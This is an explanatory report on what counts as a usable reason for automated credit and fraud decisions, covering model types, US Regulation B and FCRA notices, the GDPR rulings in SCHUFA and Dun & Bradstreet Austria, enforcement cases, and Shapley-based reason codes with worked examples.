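# What counts as a usable reason for an automated credit or fraud decision

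## How credit and fraud decisions are automated, and who needs a reason

Banks, lenders and payment firms automate many decisions about individual customers. Software computes a score from data about the customer and compares it with a threshold. The result triggers an action, such as approving or refusing a loan, letting a card payment through, blocking it, or freezing the account. Lenders scored applicants with simple statistical formulas for decades before the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Many firms now use models that combine far more inputs, in ways an employee cannot follow by reading the model, which makes it harder to tell customers why a decision went against them.

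A usable reason accurately states why a firm made a decision and lets the recipient correct an error, contest the outcome, change their situation or review the case. Whether a statement does this depends on how the firm reached the decision and who is asking.

### A loan application

A person who applies for a loan fills in a form with her income, her address and the amount she wants. The lender then obtains her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of what people borrow and how they repay. Software turns these records into inputs for a model, such as her card utilisation (the balance on her credit cards divided by their combined limit) and the number of loans and cards she has applied for in recent months. The model converts the inputs into a score for how likely she is to repay. The software approves applications that reach the pass mark and refuses the rest, though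 some lenders have staff review cases near the pass mark.

The lender sets the pass mark according to the losses it is willing to accept. Raising the mark turns away more people who would default, but also more who would have repaid. Lenders also apply fixed rules, such as a minimum age, and refuse applicants who fail one, whatever their score. A refusal can therefore result from the bureau's records, the calculation of an input, the model, the pass mark or a rule outside the model, and an explanation of the score covers only some of these causes.

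Take an invented applicant whose lender scores four factors:

| Factor | Her points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 70 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 65 |
| Past delinquencies (missed or late payments) | 60 | 80 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 55 |
| Total | 145 | 270 |

The pass mark is 200. She falls 55 points short, and the lender refuses the loan.

### A card payment

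A card payment goes through similar stages in a moment. When a customer taps her card, the shop's terminal sends the bank that issued it a request with the amount, the type of shop and the location. The bank's software compares these details with the card's recent history, including how much the holder usually spends, where she spends it, and how long ago she last made a payment. A model turns the comparison into a fraud score. If the score is low, the payment goes through. If it crosses the threshold, the bank may decline the payment, ask the customer to confirm it with a passcode, or freeze the account until a member of staff reviews the case. Unlike the loan applicant, the cardholder did not ask to be assessed, and she may not know that a model assesses her until a payment fails.

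Fraud is rare among payments, and this limits what a flag can mean. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and that a model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments. It flags 800 fraudulent payments and misses 200. The honest payments number 999,000, and 0.5% of them is 4,995. The bank therefore has 5,795 flagged payments, and the share of these that are fraudulent is

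800 / (800 + 4,995) = 13.8%.

The model wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest payments, yet it flags roughly six honest payments for every fraudulent one. This ratio depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent. If the base rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the same model would produce 12,950 flags, and 61.8% of them would be fraud. At 0.1%, the bank would have to cut wrong flags to about 0.08% of honest payments for half of its flags to be correct.

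A notice that reads "this payment looked like fraud" would describe all 5,795 payments equally well, so it would not help staff separate the 800 from the 4,995. It would also give an honest cardholder nothing specific to answer.

### Scorecards, boosted trees and neural networks

The invented applicant's lender uses a points scorecard, the oldest and simplest of the models in common use. A scorecard divides each factor into bands, such as utilisation under 30%, and assigns points to each band. Analysts usually derive the points by logistic regression, which weights the inputs so that their sum best predicts the odds of repayment, and then rescale the weights to convenient whole numbers. If a lender scaled its card so that every 20 points doubled the odds, an applicant 55 points short of the pass mark would have odds of repayment about 6.7 times lower than someone exactly at it. The factors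 do not interact, so the applicant gets 20 points for her utilisation whether her credit history is two years long or twenty.

A boosted-tree model consists of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The training software builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The score is the sum of all the trees' outputs. A tree may test utilisation only after testing length of history, so high utilisation can count heavily against someone with a short history and hardly at all against someone with a long one. These interactions account for part of such models' accuracy, but they also mean that utilisation is no longer worth a fixed number of points.

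A neural network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the final output matches past outcomes. According to *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, networks with many layers can learn directly from raw inputs, such as a sequence of transactions, without analysts first designing inputs such as "utilisation". This helps with fraud detection, where the pattern over time matters, but it also means that the quantities inside the network may not correspond to anything with a name.

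### Explainability and interpretability

Writers do not use the words "explainability" and "interpretability" consistently when they discuss how well people can understand such models. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, such as why it recommended refusing an application. It defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at that recommendation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the US standards institute NIST assigned the two meanings the other way round in 2023, and that some of the literature uses the words interchangeably. Their definitions are more useful for lending and payments because they separate what a customer usually asks about from what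 an engineer can inspect.

On these definitions an interpretable model is also explainable, but the reverse does not hold. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues count single decision trees as inherently interpretable, along with generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input. A points scorecard is one such additive model. With a boosted-tree model of several hundred trees, anyone with the file could trace the applicant through every tree and reproduce her score exactly, but would still struggle to say what had mattered. The paper cites a rough estimate that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes at once. Many scorecards have more than seven lines, but a reader can take them one line at a time, unlike the boosted trees, because the lines do not affect one another.

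For models that nobody can read in this way, firms turn to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method is used to explain the output afterwards. Such an explanation can be wrong about the model, so it matters whether it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually drove the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also treat explainability as a matter of degree. A supervisor who examines a model may conclude that it is explainable "to a certain extent", and how much explainability is enough depends on the use and on who is assessing it.

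### How widely firms use these models

A 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance covered 352 financial firms, among other organisations, and found that 57% of the firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. Fraud detection was one of only two applications with a relatively high rate of full deployment, while credit risk modelling was among those still mostly in pilot or development. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports on another 2026 survey, in which Finastra questioned more than 1,500 senior executives at large firms and found that 71% were running or piloting AI for risk management and fraud detection. That category is broader, and Finastra sells software to the industry, so the Cambridge figures are the safer guide.

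The 54% figure does not show how many lenders use models that their own staff cannot read. Young financial technology companies made up 203 of the 352 firms, a larger share than they have of lending. The Cambridge definition of machine learning also includes methods as simple as logistic regression, so a lender with a fairly traditional scoring formula could count as a user of AI. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* that broad definitions may include basic statistical models that the industry has used for many years.

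In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' treatment of customers, published their fourth survey on AI in October 2026. Of 196 responding firms, 86% used AI, against 75% in 2024, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the questions had changed between the two surveys. Firms were much more cautious about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through several steps of their own. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, and Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to do things such as approve customer outcomes or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. An ordinary scoring model with a threshold can refuse a loan or decline a payment without being an agent in this sense, so the low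 figures for agents don't show that humans still make nearly all credit and fraud decisions. The percentages also count firms rather than decisions, so they don't show how many refusals and blocked payments take effect before a human has judged the case.

### The person affected, the reviewer and the supervisor

The person affected by a decision wants to know whether it rests on a mistake, whether she has grounds to contest it, and what she could change before she applies again. She needs what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call a local explanation, which identifies the inputs behind a single output, rather than a description of the whole model. In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators' "wait-and-see" approach to AI, arguing that it left consumers exposed to opaque automated decisions (Deschamps Marquis, 2026, *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators'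 Approach To Artificial Intelligence*).

A reviewer is a member of staff who checks a model's decision on a single case and confirms or overturns it. The bank in the example above has 5,795 flagged payments, and its reviewers must find the legitimate ones quickly. Like the customer, a reviewer needs a local explanation, but the reviewer can do more with it because they see the account history and can phone the cardholder. A helpful reason points to something the reviewer can check, such as a delivery address the customer has never used before, whereas a score of 0.93 alone adds little to the model's verdict.

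Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, ask whether a model is sound and lawful across all the cases it handles. To judge this, they need a global explanation, an account of the model's general behaviour, as do developers and a bank's own validators. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records a view among regulated firms that the traditional approach of tracing how inputs map to outputs is no longer tenable for increasingly complex models. Several participants wanted more weight on testing and monitoring outcomes. The firms were speaking largely of generative AI and agents, and as the supervised parties they have an interest in the answer. Even if they are right about validation, their proposal would not help the refused applicant, because tests can show that a model performs well over 100,000 applications without showing why it scored hers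 at 145.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that most existing explainability requirements do not distinguish between these audiences. When the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, it found that some firms had assumed their AI outputs were clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. A firm that bought its model may also be unable to explain a decision. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that UK firms rated as highly material in the 2026 survey, and Legal 500 reports that for these systems 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements.

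### Tests of a usable reason

A usable reason must be true and specific, and its recipient must be able to act on it. To be true, it must describe something that affected this particular decision. If the lender told the invented applicant that her income was too low, that reason would be false even if her income were low, because income is not among the four factors that produced her 145 points. "High card utilisation" would be a true reason, because she scored only 20 of 70 points for it.

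A usable reason must be specific, which excludes accurate statements that fit almost everyone who is refused. "Your application did not reach the required score" is true of every applicant who scores below 200. "Your credit record" is hardly better, because it could refer to any of the applicant's four factors. US credit law also requires lenders to give specific reasons.

Whether a reason is useful depends on who receives it. "Short credit history" is specific and true of the applicant, who scored 35 of 65 points on that factor. She cannot lengthen her history by next month, but she can check whether the bureau has left out an old account, and so can a reviewer. A supervisor who read that reason in her file would learn almost nothing about whether the lender weights length of history defensibly across all its customers.

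## What the law accepts as a reason

A lender in the United States must give a refused applicant a short list of the factors that counted most against her. European data protection law gives a person the right to learn how an automated decision about her was made. The two requirements overlap, but a notice that meets one may not meet the other, and a lawful notice may be of little use to the applicant.

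### The American list of factors

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and requires creditors to give reasons for an adverse action, which is a refusal of credit or a change of terms to the customer's disadvantage. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, a creditor has 30 days once an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to receive them. The duty also covers adverse action on existing accounts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

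The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Regulation B, as quoted in a bankers' forum thread, *Reg B adverse action*, expressly prohibits a creditor from citing only its internal standards or policies, or saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender in the earlier example would therefore break the rule if it wrote only "you scored 145 and our pass mark is 200", even though that statement is true and exact.

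The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explains how to apply the section in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. A creditor that refuses someone because of a credit score may list only factors in that scoring system, and it must list every factor that was a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant would not see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan (the CFPB's example is "age of automobile").

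The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, though the CFPB considers that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A creditor also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence". The CFPB accepts more than one method of identifying the principal factors behind a score.

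Suppose the lender sends its applicant this notice:

> We are unable to approve your application. Our principal reasons were: card utilisation; length of credit history; recent applications for credit.

She scored 50 points below the maximum on utilisation, 30 below on length of history, 25 below on recent applications and 20 below on past delinquencies. The notice lists the first three factors, which account for 105 of the 125 points she lost. It would probably comply, because each factor it lists is specific and was scored by the lender. The lender does not have to disclose her total, the pass mark or the points she lost on each factor.

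With this notice, she can order her bureau file and check whether it shows the right credit limits, or whether someone else's loan applications appear in it. But she cannot tell how far her utilisation would have to fall, or whether lowering it would be enough. She can at least guess that it was too high. With a factor such as "number of open accounts", she might not even know whether she had too few or too many, because a model can lower a score for either.

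Section 1002.9 covers decisions by people as well as by software. When an employee judges an application, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the employee actually reviewed. Many lenders use both methods, and their reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scoring stage but is refused by an employee must receive the employee's reasons, even if the score covered the same factors. If the score falls into a middle band and an employee then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. When a refusal results from a fixed rule, such as one against lending to minors or to people who have declared bankruptcy, the lender must disclose the specific factor in that rule. Reasons drawn from the scorecard would be false in that case.

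Creditors must also keep these reasons separate from the key factors they disclose under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The FCRA requires a creditor that used a credit score in an adverse action to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries about the consumer is one of them. These factors explain the score and can differ from the principal reasons for the creditor's decision. For example, an applicant's bureau score might suffer mainly from an old missed payment, while the lender, using its own scorecard, rejects her mainly for high utilisation. The CFPB states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. Telling an applicant that the creditor obtained and used her credit report does not satisfy ECOA either. If delinquent debts in the report led to the refusal, the creditor must name the delinquent debts.

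### Two withdrawn circulars and an amended regulation

The CFPB twice addressed how these rules apply to models that are hard to explain. In Circular 2022-03 it held that the legal requirement is the same whether a creditor uses machine learning or conventional methods. ABA Banking Journal (2022) quotes the agency's position that a creditor cannot excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". On this view, a lender that could not find out why its model refused someone could not lawfully use the model to refuse credit.

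The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) concluded that a creditor may not rely solely on the unmodified checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's appendix of sample notices if the items on it do not reflect the principal reasons for the decision. Lenders had an obvious incentive to tick the nearest item, but complex models may use data that nobody had in mind when the checklist was written, so the nearest item can be inaccurate. The circular's text, as reposted by Compliance Alliance, shows that the CFPB took this rule from Regulation B itself, under which a creditor does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed".

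The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the rules that the circulars explained. ECOA, section 1002.9 and the passage about the closest factor still bind creditors, and the commentary still requires them to disclose the factors they actually scored. None of these contains an exception for models that the creditor cannot explain. However, the withdrawal removed the CFPB's explicit statement that complexity is no defence, so a lender now has slightly more room to argue that it is one, though the text of the rules offers little support.

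The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, in a final rule issued on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The amendments concern what counts as discrimination. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the CFPB concluded that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group without any intention to do so. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). A separate final rule revised requirements under section 1071 of another statute.

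The amendments appear to have left the duty to give reasons unchanged. A copy of Regulation B on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, still refers to the requirement in section 1002.9 and includes the sample notice with its heading for principal reasons. But the amendments may make those reasons more important to some applicants. Someone who suspects that a factor works against people like her can no longer use one federal argument about its effects, and the notice may be the only document that shows her the lender used the factor.

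### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions in many areas besides credit. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

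Article 15 adds a right of access. At least for decisions covered by Article 22, a person can obtain from a firm that uses her data "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The wording did not make clear whether she could demand an explanation of her own case or only a general description of the system. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not list one among its safeguards. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of this in two cases about companies that score consumers for other firms.

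#### SCHUFA

SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, calculates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan, and sells this score to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its methods, but it would not disclose the elements in the calculation or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

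If SCHUFA were right that only the bank made a decision, nobody would have owed her an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU (2023) relied on this gap when it held that a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to agree to, refuse or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low, and the CJEU accepted that this met the condition.

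Under the ruling, credit agencies owe the person the information in Article 15, and they need one of the three exceptions in Article 22 to produce such scores at all, because the Court reads that article as a prohibition in principle. It left the German court to decide whether German law on scoring provides a valid exception. The Court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. If a bank weighs the score against its own records and often departs from it, the agency has a better argument that it only helped with the bank's decision.

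#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the later case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it disclosed, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company's response did not meet Article 15, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered that the company had done enough.

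Another Austrian court then appointed an expert to help work out what the company should hand over. The expert said the company should disclose at least the personal data it used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to the customer for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check this information. The court suspected that what the company had told her was untrue, and it saw little point in a right of access that a firm could satisfy with incorrect information.

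In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives the person a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's personal data to reach the result. Some language versions of the GDPR stress that the information should be useful or relevant, while others stress its importance, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also tied the right to its purpose, reasoning that a person who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it.

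The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a firm cannot meet its duty merely by providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The firm must explain its operations even when they are complex, which is close to what the CFPB had written in its first circular. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. It also required the company to explain the mismatch between the favourable information it had given the customer and the profiling that led to her being refused.

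A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR precludes a national rule like Austria's, under which a trade secret generally defeated the right of access. SCHUFA's general appeal to trade secrecy in its reply to OQ would therefore no longer be enough on its own.

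This procedure also partly addresses the Austrian court's worry about false explanations. An official who has the formula can test whether the explanation matches it, but the person who receives the explanation generally cannot. That person has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct.

### One refusal under both rules

The applicant's lender, if it were subject to the GDPR, would have to go further than the three factors in its American notice. It might write:

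> We used four figures from your credit bureau file: your card utilisation, the length of your credit history, your past delinquencies and your recent applications for credit. Each earns points from a fixed table, and we approve applicants who reach 200. You received 145. Full points for utilisation would have brought you to 195, and five more points for recent applications would then have brought you to the 200 needed for approval.

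This notice explains how the lender used the data and what would have changed the outcome, which the American notice does not. It also shows that improving the top factor on the American list could not by itself have got the application approved. The explanation would be clearer still if it translated the points into balances and dates.

The table applies the two sets of rules to shorter statements the lender might make. Its conclusions are interpretations of the rules' wording, since no court or agency has ruled on this invented case.

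| Statement to the applicant | Regulation B | GDPR, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score was below our minimum." | Insufficient by express rule | Insufficient: identifies none of the data used |
| "Card utilisation; length of credit history; recent applications." | Probably sufficient | Probably insufficient: names data without explaining their use |
| "Your income was too low." | False: the lender did not score income | False for the same reason |
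| The complete points table, without comment | Insufficient: does not pick out the principal reasons | Possibly sufficient for a four-line scorecard, but not for a complex formula |
| "With full points for utilisation and five more for recent applications, we would have approved you." | Probably insufficient: omits length of history | A court could accept it |

The last row matters for firms that operate in both the United States and Europe. A statement of what would have changed the outcome needs to mention only enough factors to reach the pass mark. Length of history lowered the applicant's score more than recent applications did, so it would probably count as a principal reason in the United States, and Regulation B forbids a creditor to omit a principal reason. The longer European explanation includes all four figures but doesn't identify which were the principal reasons. To use one text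 in both markets, a lender would have to add the American list of principal reasons to the European explanation.

The duties also cover different decisions. The American rule applies even when a loan officer refuses an applicant without looking at a score, while the right to an explanation in the two CJEU cases depends on an automated decision. But the GDPR also applied to a phone contract, where nobody had asked for a loan. An American creditor must send notice of a refusal without waiting for a complaint, whereas a European customer has to make a request under Article 15 and may then have to dispute whether the answer is adequate, as the Austrian customer did for years.

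### Missing reasons in Berlin and Hamburg

German data protection authorities have fined firms that rejected credit card applications automatically and then failed to explain the decisions. In *Computer sagt Nein* ("Computer says no", 2023), the Berlin data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) announced a €300,000 fine against a bank. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and records infringements of Articles 5, 15 and 22. The customer had a high, regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why the bank had turned him down, it replied with general information about its scoring procedure and did not address his case, according to MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine due to GDPR violation*.

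BlnBDI (2024), in its summary of the year's fines, gives the ground for the fine as the bank's refusal to provide comprehensible information about its reasons. The commissioner did not object to the rejection itself. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes commissioner Meike Kamp as saying that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner". She took this position about half a year before the SCHUFA judgment and almost two years before the ruling in the Austrian case, so the CJEU confirmed an approach that at least one authority was already enforcing.

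After both judgments, Hamburg's authority (HmbBfDI) imposed a larger fine of €492,000 on a financial company for violating customers' rights in automated decisions, according to its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). Algorithms had rejected several customers' credit card applications although their credit standing was good. When the customers asked why, the company sent boilerplate, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports.

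In both cities, the authority acted in cases where applicants appeared creditworthy, and the Austrian customer also had information that suggested very good credit. Such applicants have reason to suspect a mistake, but someone with a few missed payments may accept a refusal without asking why, even if it rested on an error. Fines that begin with complaints are therefore a poor guide to how often firms give inadequate explanations.

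### Allegedly false reasons in Massachusetts

The German firms' reasons were too general to use, whereas the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest Operations gave loan applicants specific reasons that were wrong. Earnest makes and refinances student loans, and it used a series of models and fixed rules to judge applications. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has tested them. The payment also covers other claims, including discrimination, so the total does not show how much was for the allegedly wrong reasons.

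The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the investigation, describes how declined applicants allegedly received inaccurate reasons. An employee who declined an applicant could choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked factors that Earnest's models used, including school rank, degree type and the average loan default rate at the applicant's institution. When the real reason was missing, the employee picked another from the menu. Regulation B forbids this shortcut by barring creditors from ticking the closest item on the sample form.

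Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. According to the attorney general, this model sometimes produced no specific reason, and the application then went to an employee, who had to determine why the lending model had declined it without any insight into that model's decision. Whatever the employee wrote would have been a guess, and the applicant might not have been able to tell it from an accurate reason.

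These were different failures, and only the later one had much to do with models that people cannot read. Earnest's early model for refinancing loans was a scorecard, with variables and weights that people had selected. Anyone with access to it could have seen that the default rate at an applicant's school had lowered her score, but the menu gave the employee no way to tell her. An interpretable model does not guarantee an accurate notice, because the reason can be lost at any step between the calculation and the letter.

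The school default rate also shows why the reasons listed in a notice should be accurate even when the applicant cannot change them. The attorney general alleged that this variable, which Earnest stopped using in the refinancing model in September 2017, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White applicants. If a refused applicant's notice named it, she would have had reason to ask why other students' defaults counted against her. If the notice gave some other factor, she could not have known there was anything to contest.

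The agreement requires Earnest to have methods for ensuring that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions. Earnest must also be able to validate the accuracy of each reason on every notice. The first requirement goes further than the federal rule, Regulation B, which requires accurate reasons but does not prescribe a type of model, though it binds only Earnest.

The settlement came two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars. The attorney general based her claims about the notices on ECOA and Regulation B and brought them under the state's consumer protection law, so she did not need the circulars. Her office had investigated Earnest's policies and read its internal communications, but an applicant who received one of the notices would have seen only a plausible reason for the refusal.

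## How reasons are computed from a score, and why methods disagree

According to the Massachusetts attorney general, Earnest's employees sometimes had to explain a denial based on a model without any insight into the model. A lender can avoid guessing by calculating the reasons from the score. Lenders usually do this by comparing the applicant with other applicants on each factor and picking out the factors on which she did worst. Two lenders can do this correctly and still give her different reasons if they compare her with different groups of applicants.

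### The two comparisons in the commentary

The CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* describes two methods for selecting reasons from a credit score. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The first uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the second uses the average for all applicants. The lender can calculate these averages while developing the scoring system or while using it. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. Lenders have a legal incentive to stay close to these methods because, as the commentary's introduction explains, ECOA protects a creditor from civil liability if it follows the commentary in good faith.

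Suppose the invented applicant's lender has worked out both sets of averages for its scorecard:

| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall | Average of those who barely passed | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 50 | 15 | 55 | 20 |
| Past delinquencies | 60 | 55 | None (5 above) | 62 | 2 |
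| Recent applications | 30 | 42 | 12 | 53 | 23 |
| Total | 145 | 192 | 47 | 200 | 55 |

Compared with all applicants, she did worst on card utilisation. Compared with those who barely passed, she did worst on recent applications, and utilisation drops to third place. The ranking changes because people who barely pass at this lender also tend to have poor utilisation, but they have nearly full points for recent applications and she does not.

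After ranking the factors, the lender replaces each one with a reason code, a standard short phrase such as "too many recent applications for credit". If it listed three reasons, the applicant would see the same three factors under either comparison, but in a different order. If it listed only two, she would see either "card utilisation; length of credit history" or "recent applications; length of credit history". The commentary sets no order for the principal reasons, but the FCRA defines the key factors behind a credit score as a list ranked by their effect on the score, as the CFPB noted in its withdrawn 2023 circular.

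In this example, the average points for all applicants add up to only 192, so the lender would also refuse someone who was average on every factor. If the applicant raised her three weak factors to the average and kept her 60 points for delinquencies, she would reach 197 and still fail. Her shortfalls against those who barely passed add up to 55, exactly the number of points she needed. Comparing her with that group therefore better explains why she was refused when others were approved. However, this comparison depends on the pass mark. If the lender raised the mark, a different group would barely pass, and the same record could produce different reasons.

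The notice in the previous section ranked the factors by how far she fell below the maximum. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, describe a comparison at or near the maximum as common practice. They suggest that a percentile such as the median would arguably be more reasonable. For this applicant, comparing with the maximum ranks the factors in the same order as comparing with the average of all applicants, but in general it favours factors worth many points. Someone can easily fall 30 points short on a factor worth up to 80, even if hardly anyone gets more than 50 for it.

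### Shapley values

These comparisons work on a points scorecard because the applicant has a definite number of points for each factor. A boosted-tree model or a neural network produces a single score from all the inputs together, so the lender first has to divide that score among them. Nair and colleagues do this with the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a coalition's gains among its players. In credit scoring, the factors take the place of the players, and the lender divides the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, which is the score of a person or group chosen for comparison.

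The calculation starts with the baseline person's record. The lender replaces the values in it with the applicant's, one factor at a time, and runs the model again after each replacement. Each factor gets the change in score that followed its replacement. Because that change can depend on which factors the lender has already replaced, it repeats the exercise for every possible order and takes the average. For a factor k, the formula is

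φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out k, including the empty set. K is the total number of factors and |S| is the number in S. v(S) is the score of a mixed record minus the baseline person's score. The mixed record takes the factors in S from the applicant and the rest from the baseline person. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before k.

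With four factors, the fraction is 1/4 for the empty set, 1/12 for each of the three sets with one factor, 1/12 for each of the three pairs, and 1/4 for the set of all three other factors. These add up to 1. On a scorecard, replacing the baseline person's utilisation with the applicant's changes the score by the same amount whichever factors came before. The average of identical changes is that same change, so the formula reduces to

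φ(k) = the applicant's points for k − the baseline's points for k

If the baseline is a group, the lender averages the result over its members, which gives the applicant's points minus the group's average. Her Shapley value for utilisation is 20 − 45 = −25 against all applicants and 20 − 30 = −10 against those who barely passed. So for a scorecard, the commentary's two methods are Shapley calculations with different baselines. Her Shapley values add up to the difference between her total score and the baseline's. Against all applicants, they are −25, −15, +5 and −12, which total −47.

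For a complex model, the calculation can require a lot of computation. The lender needs the score of every possible mixed record, and the number of records doubles with each added factor. Four factors need 16 records, while 21 need more than two million. Many firms use SHAP, a family of methods that mostly approximate Shapley values. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, in which SHAP was one of the two most widely used techniques among UK firms.

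### When two factors act together

Nair and colleagues point out that the division is no longer obvious once factors interact. For example, a model might deduct 40 points only when utilisation is high and credit history is short. The applicant has both problems, and the baseline person has neither.

If the lender first changes the baseline record's utilisation to hers, the score stays the same because the history is still long. Changing the history to hers then lowers the score by 40 points, so this order attributes the whole drop to history. The opposite order attributes it all to utilisation. Averaging the two orders attributes 20 points to each factor.

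This splits the penalty fairly but misstates what each factor does. She would regain all 40 points if she lowered her utilisation enough or if her history became long enough, because either change would remove the penalty. Making both changes would still gain her only 40.

Now suppose the model deducts the 40 points when either problem is present, and no more when both are. Whichever factor the lender adds to the baseline record first gets all 40, and the average is again 20 each. But lowering her utilisation alone would not raise her score, because her short history would still trigger the penalty.

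| When the model deducts 40 points | Shapley share of each factor | Regained by fixing one | Regained by fixing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems are present | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Either problem is present | 20 | 0 | 40 |

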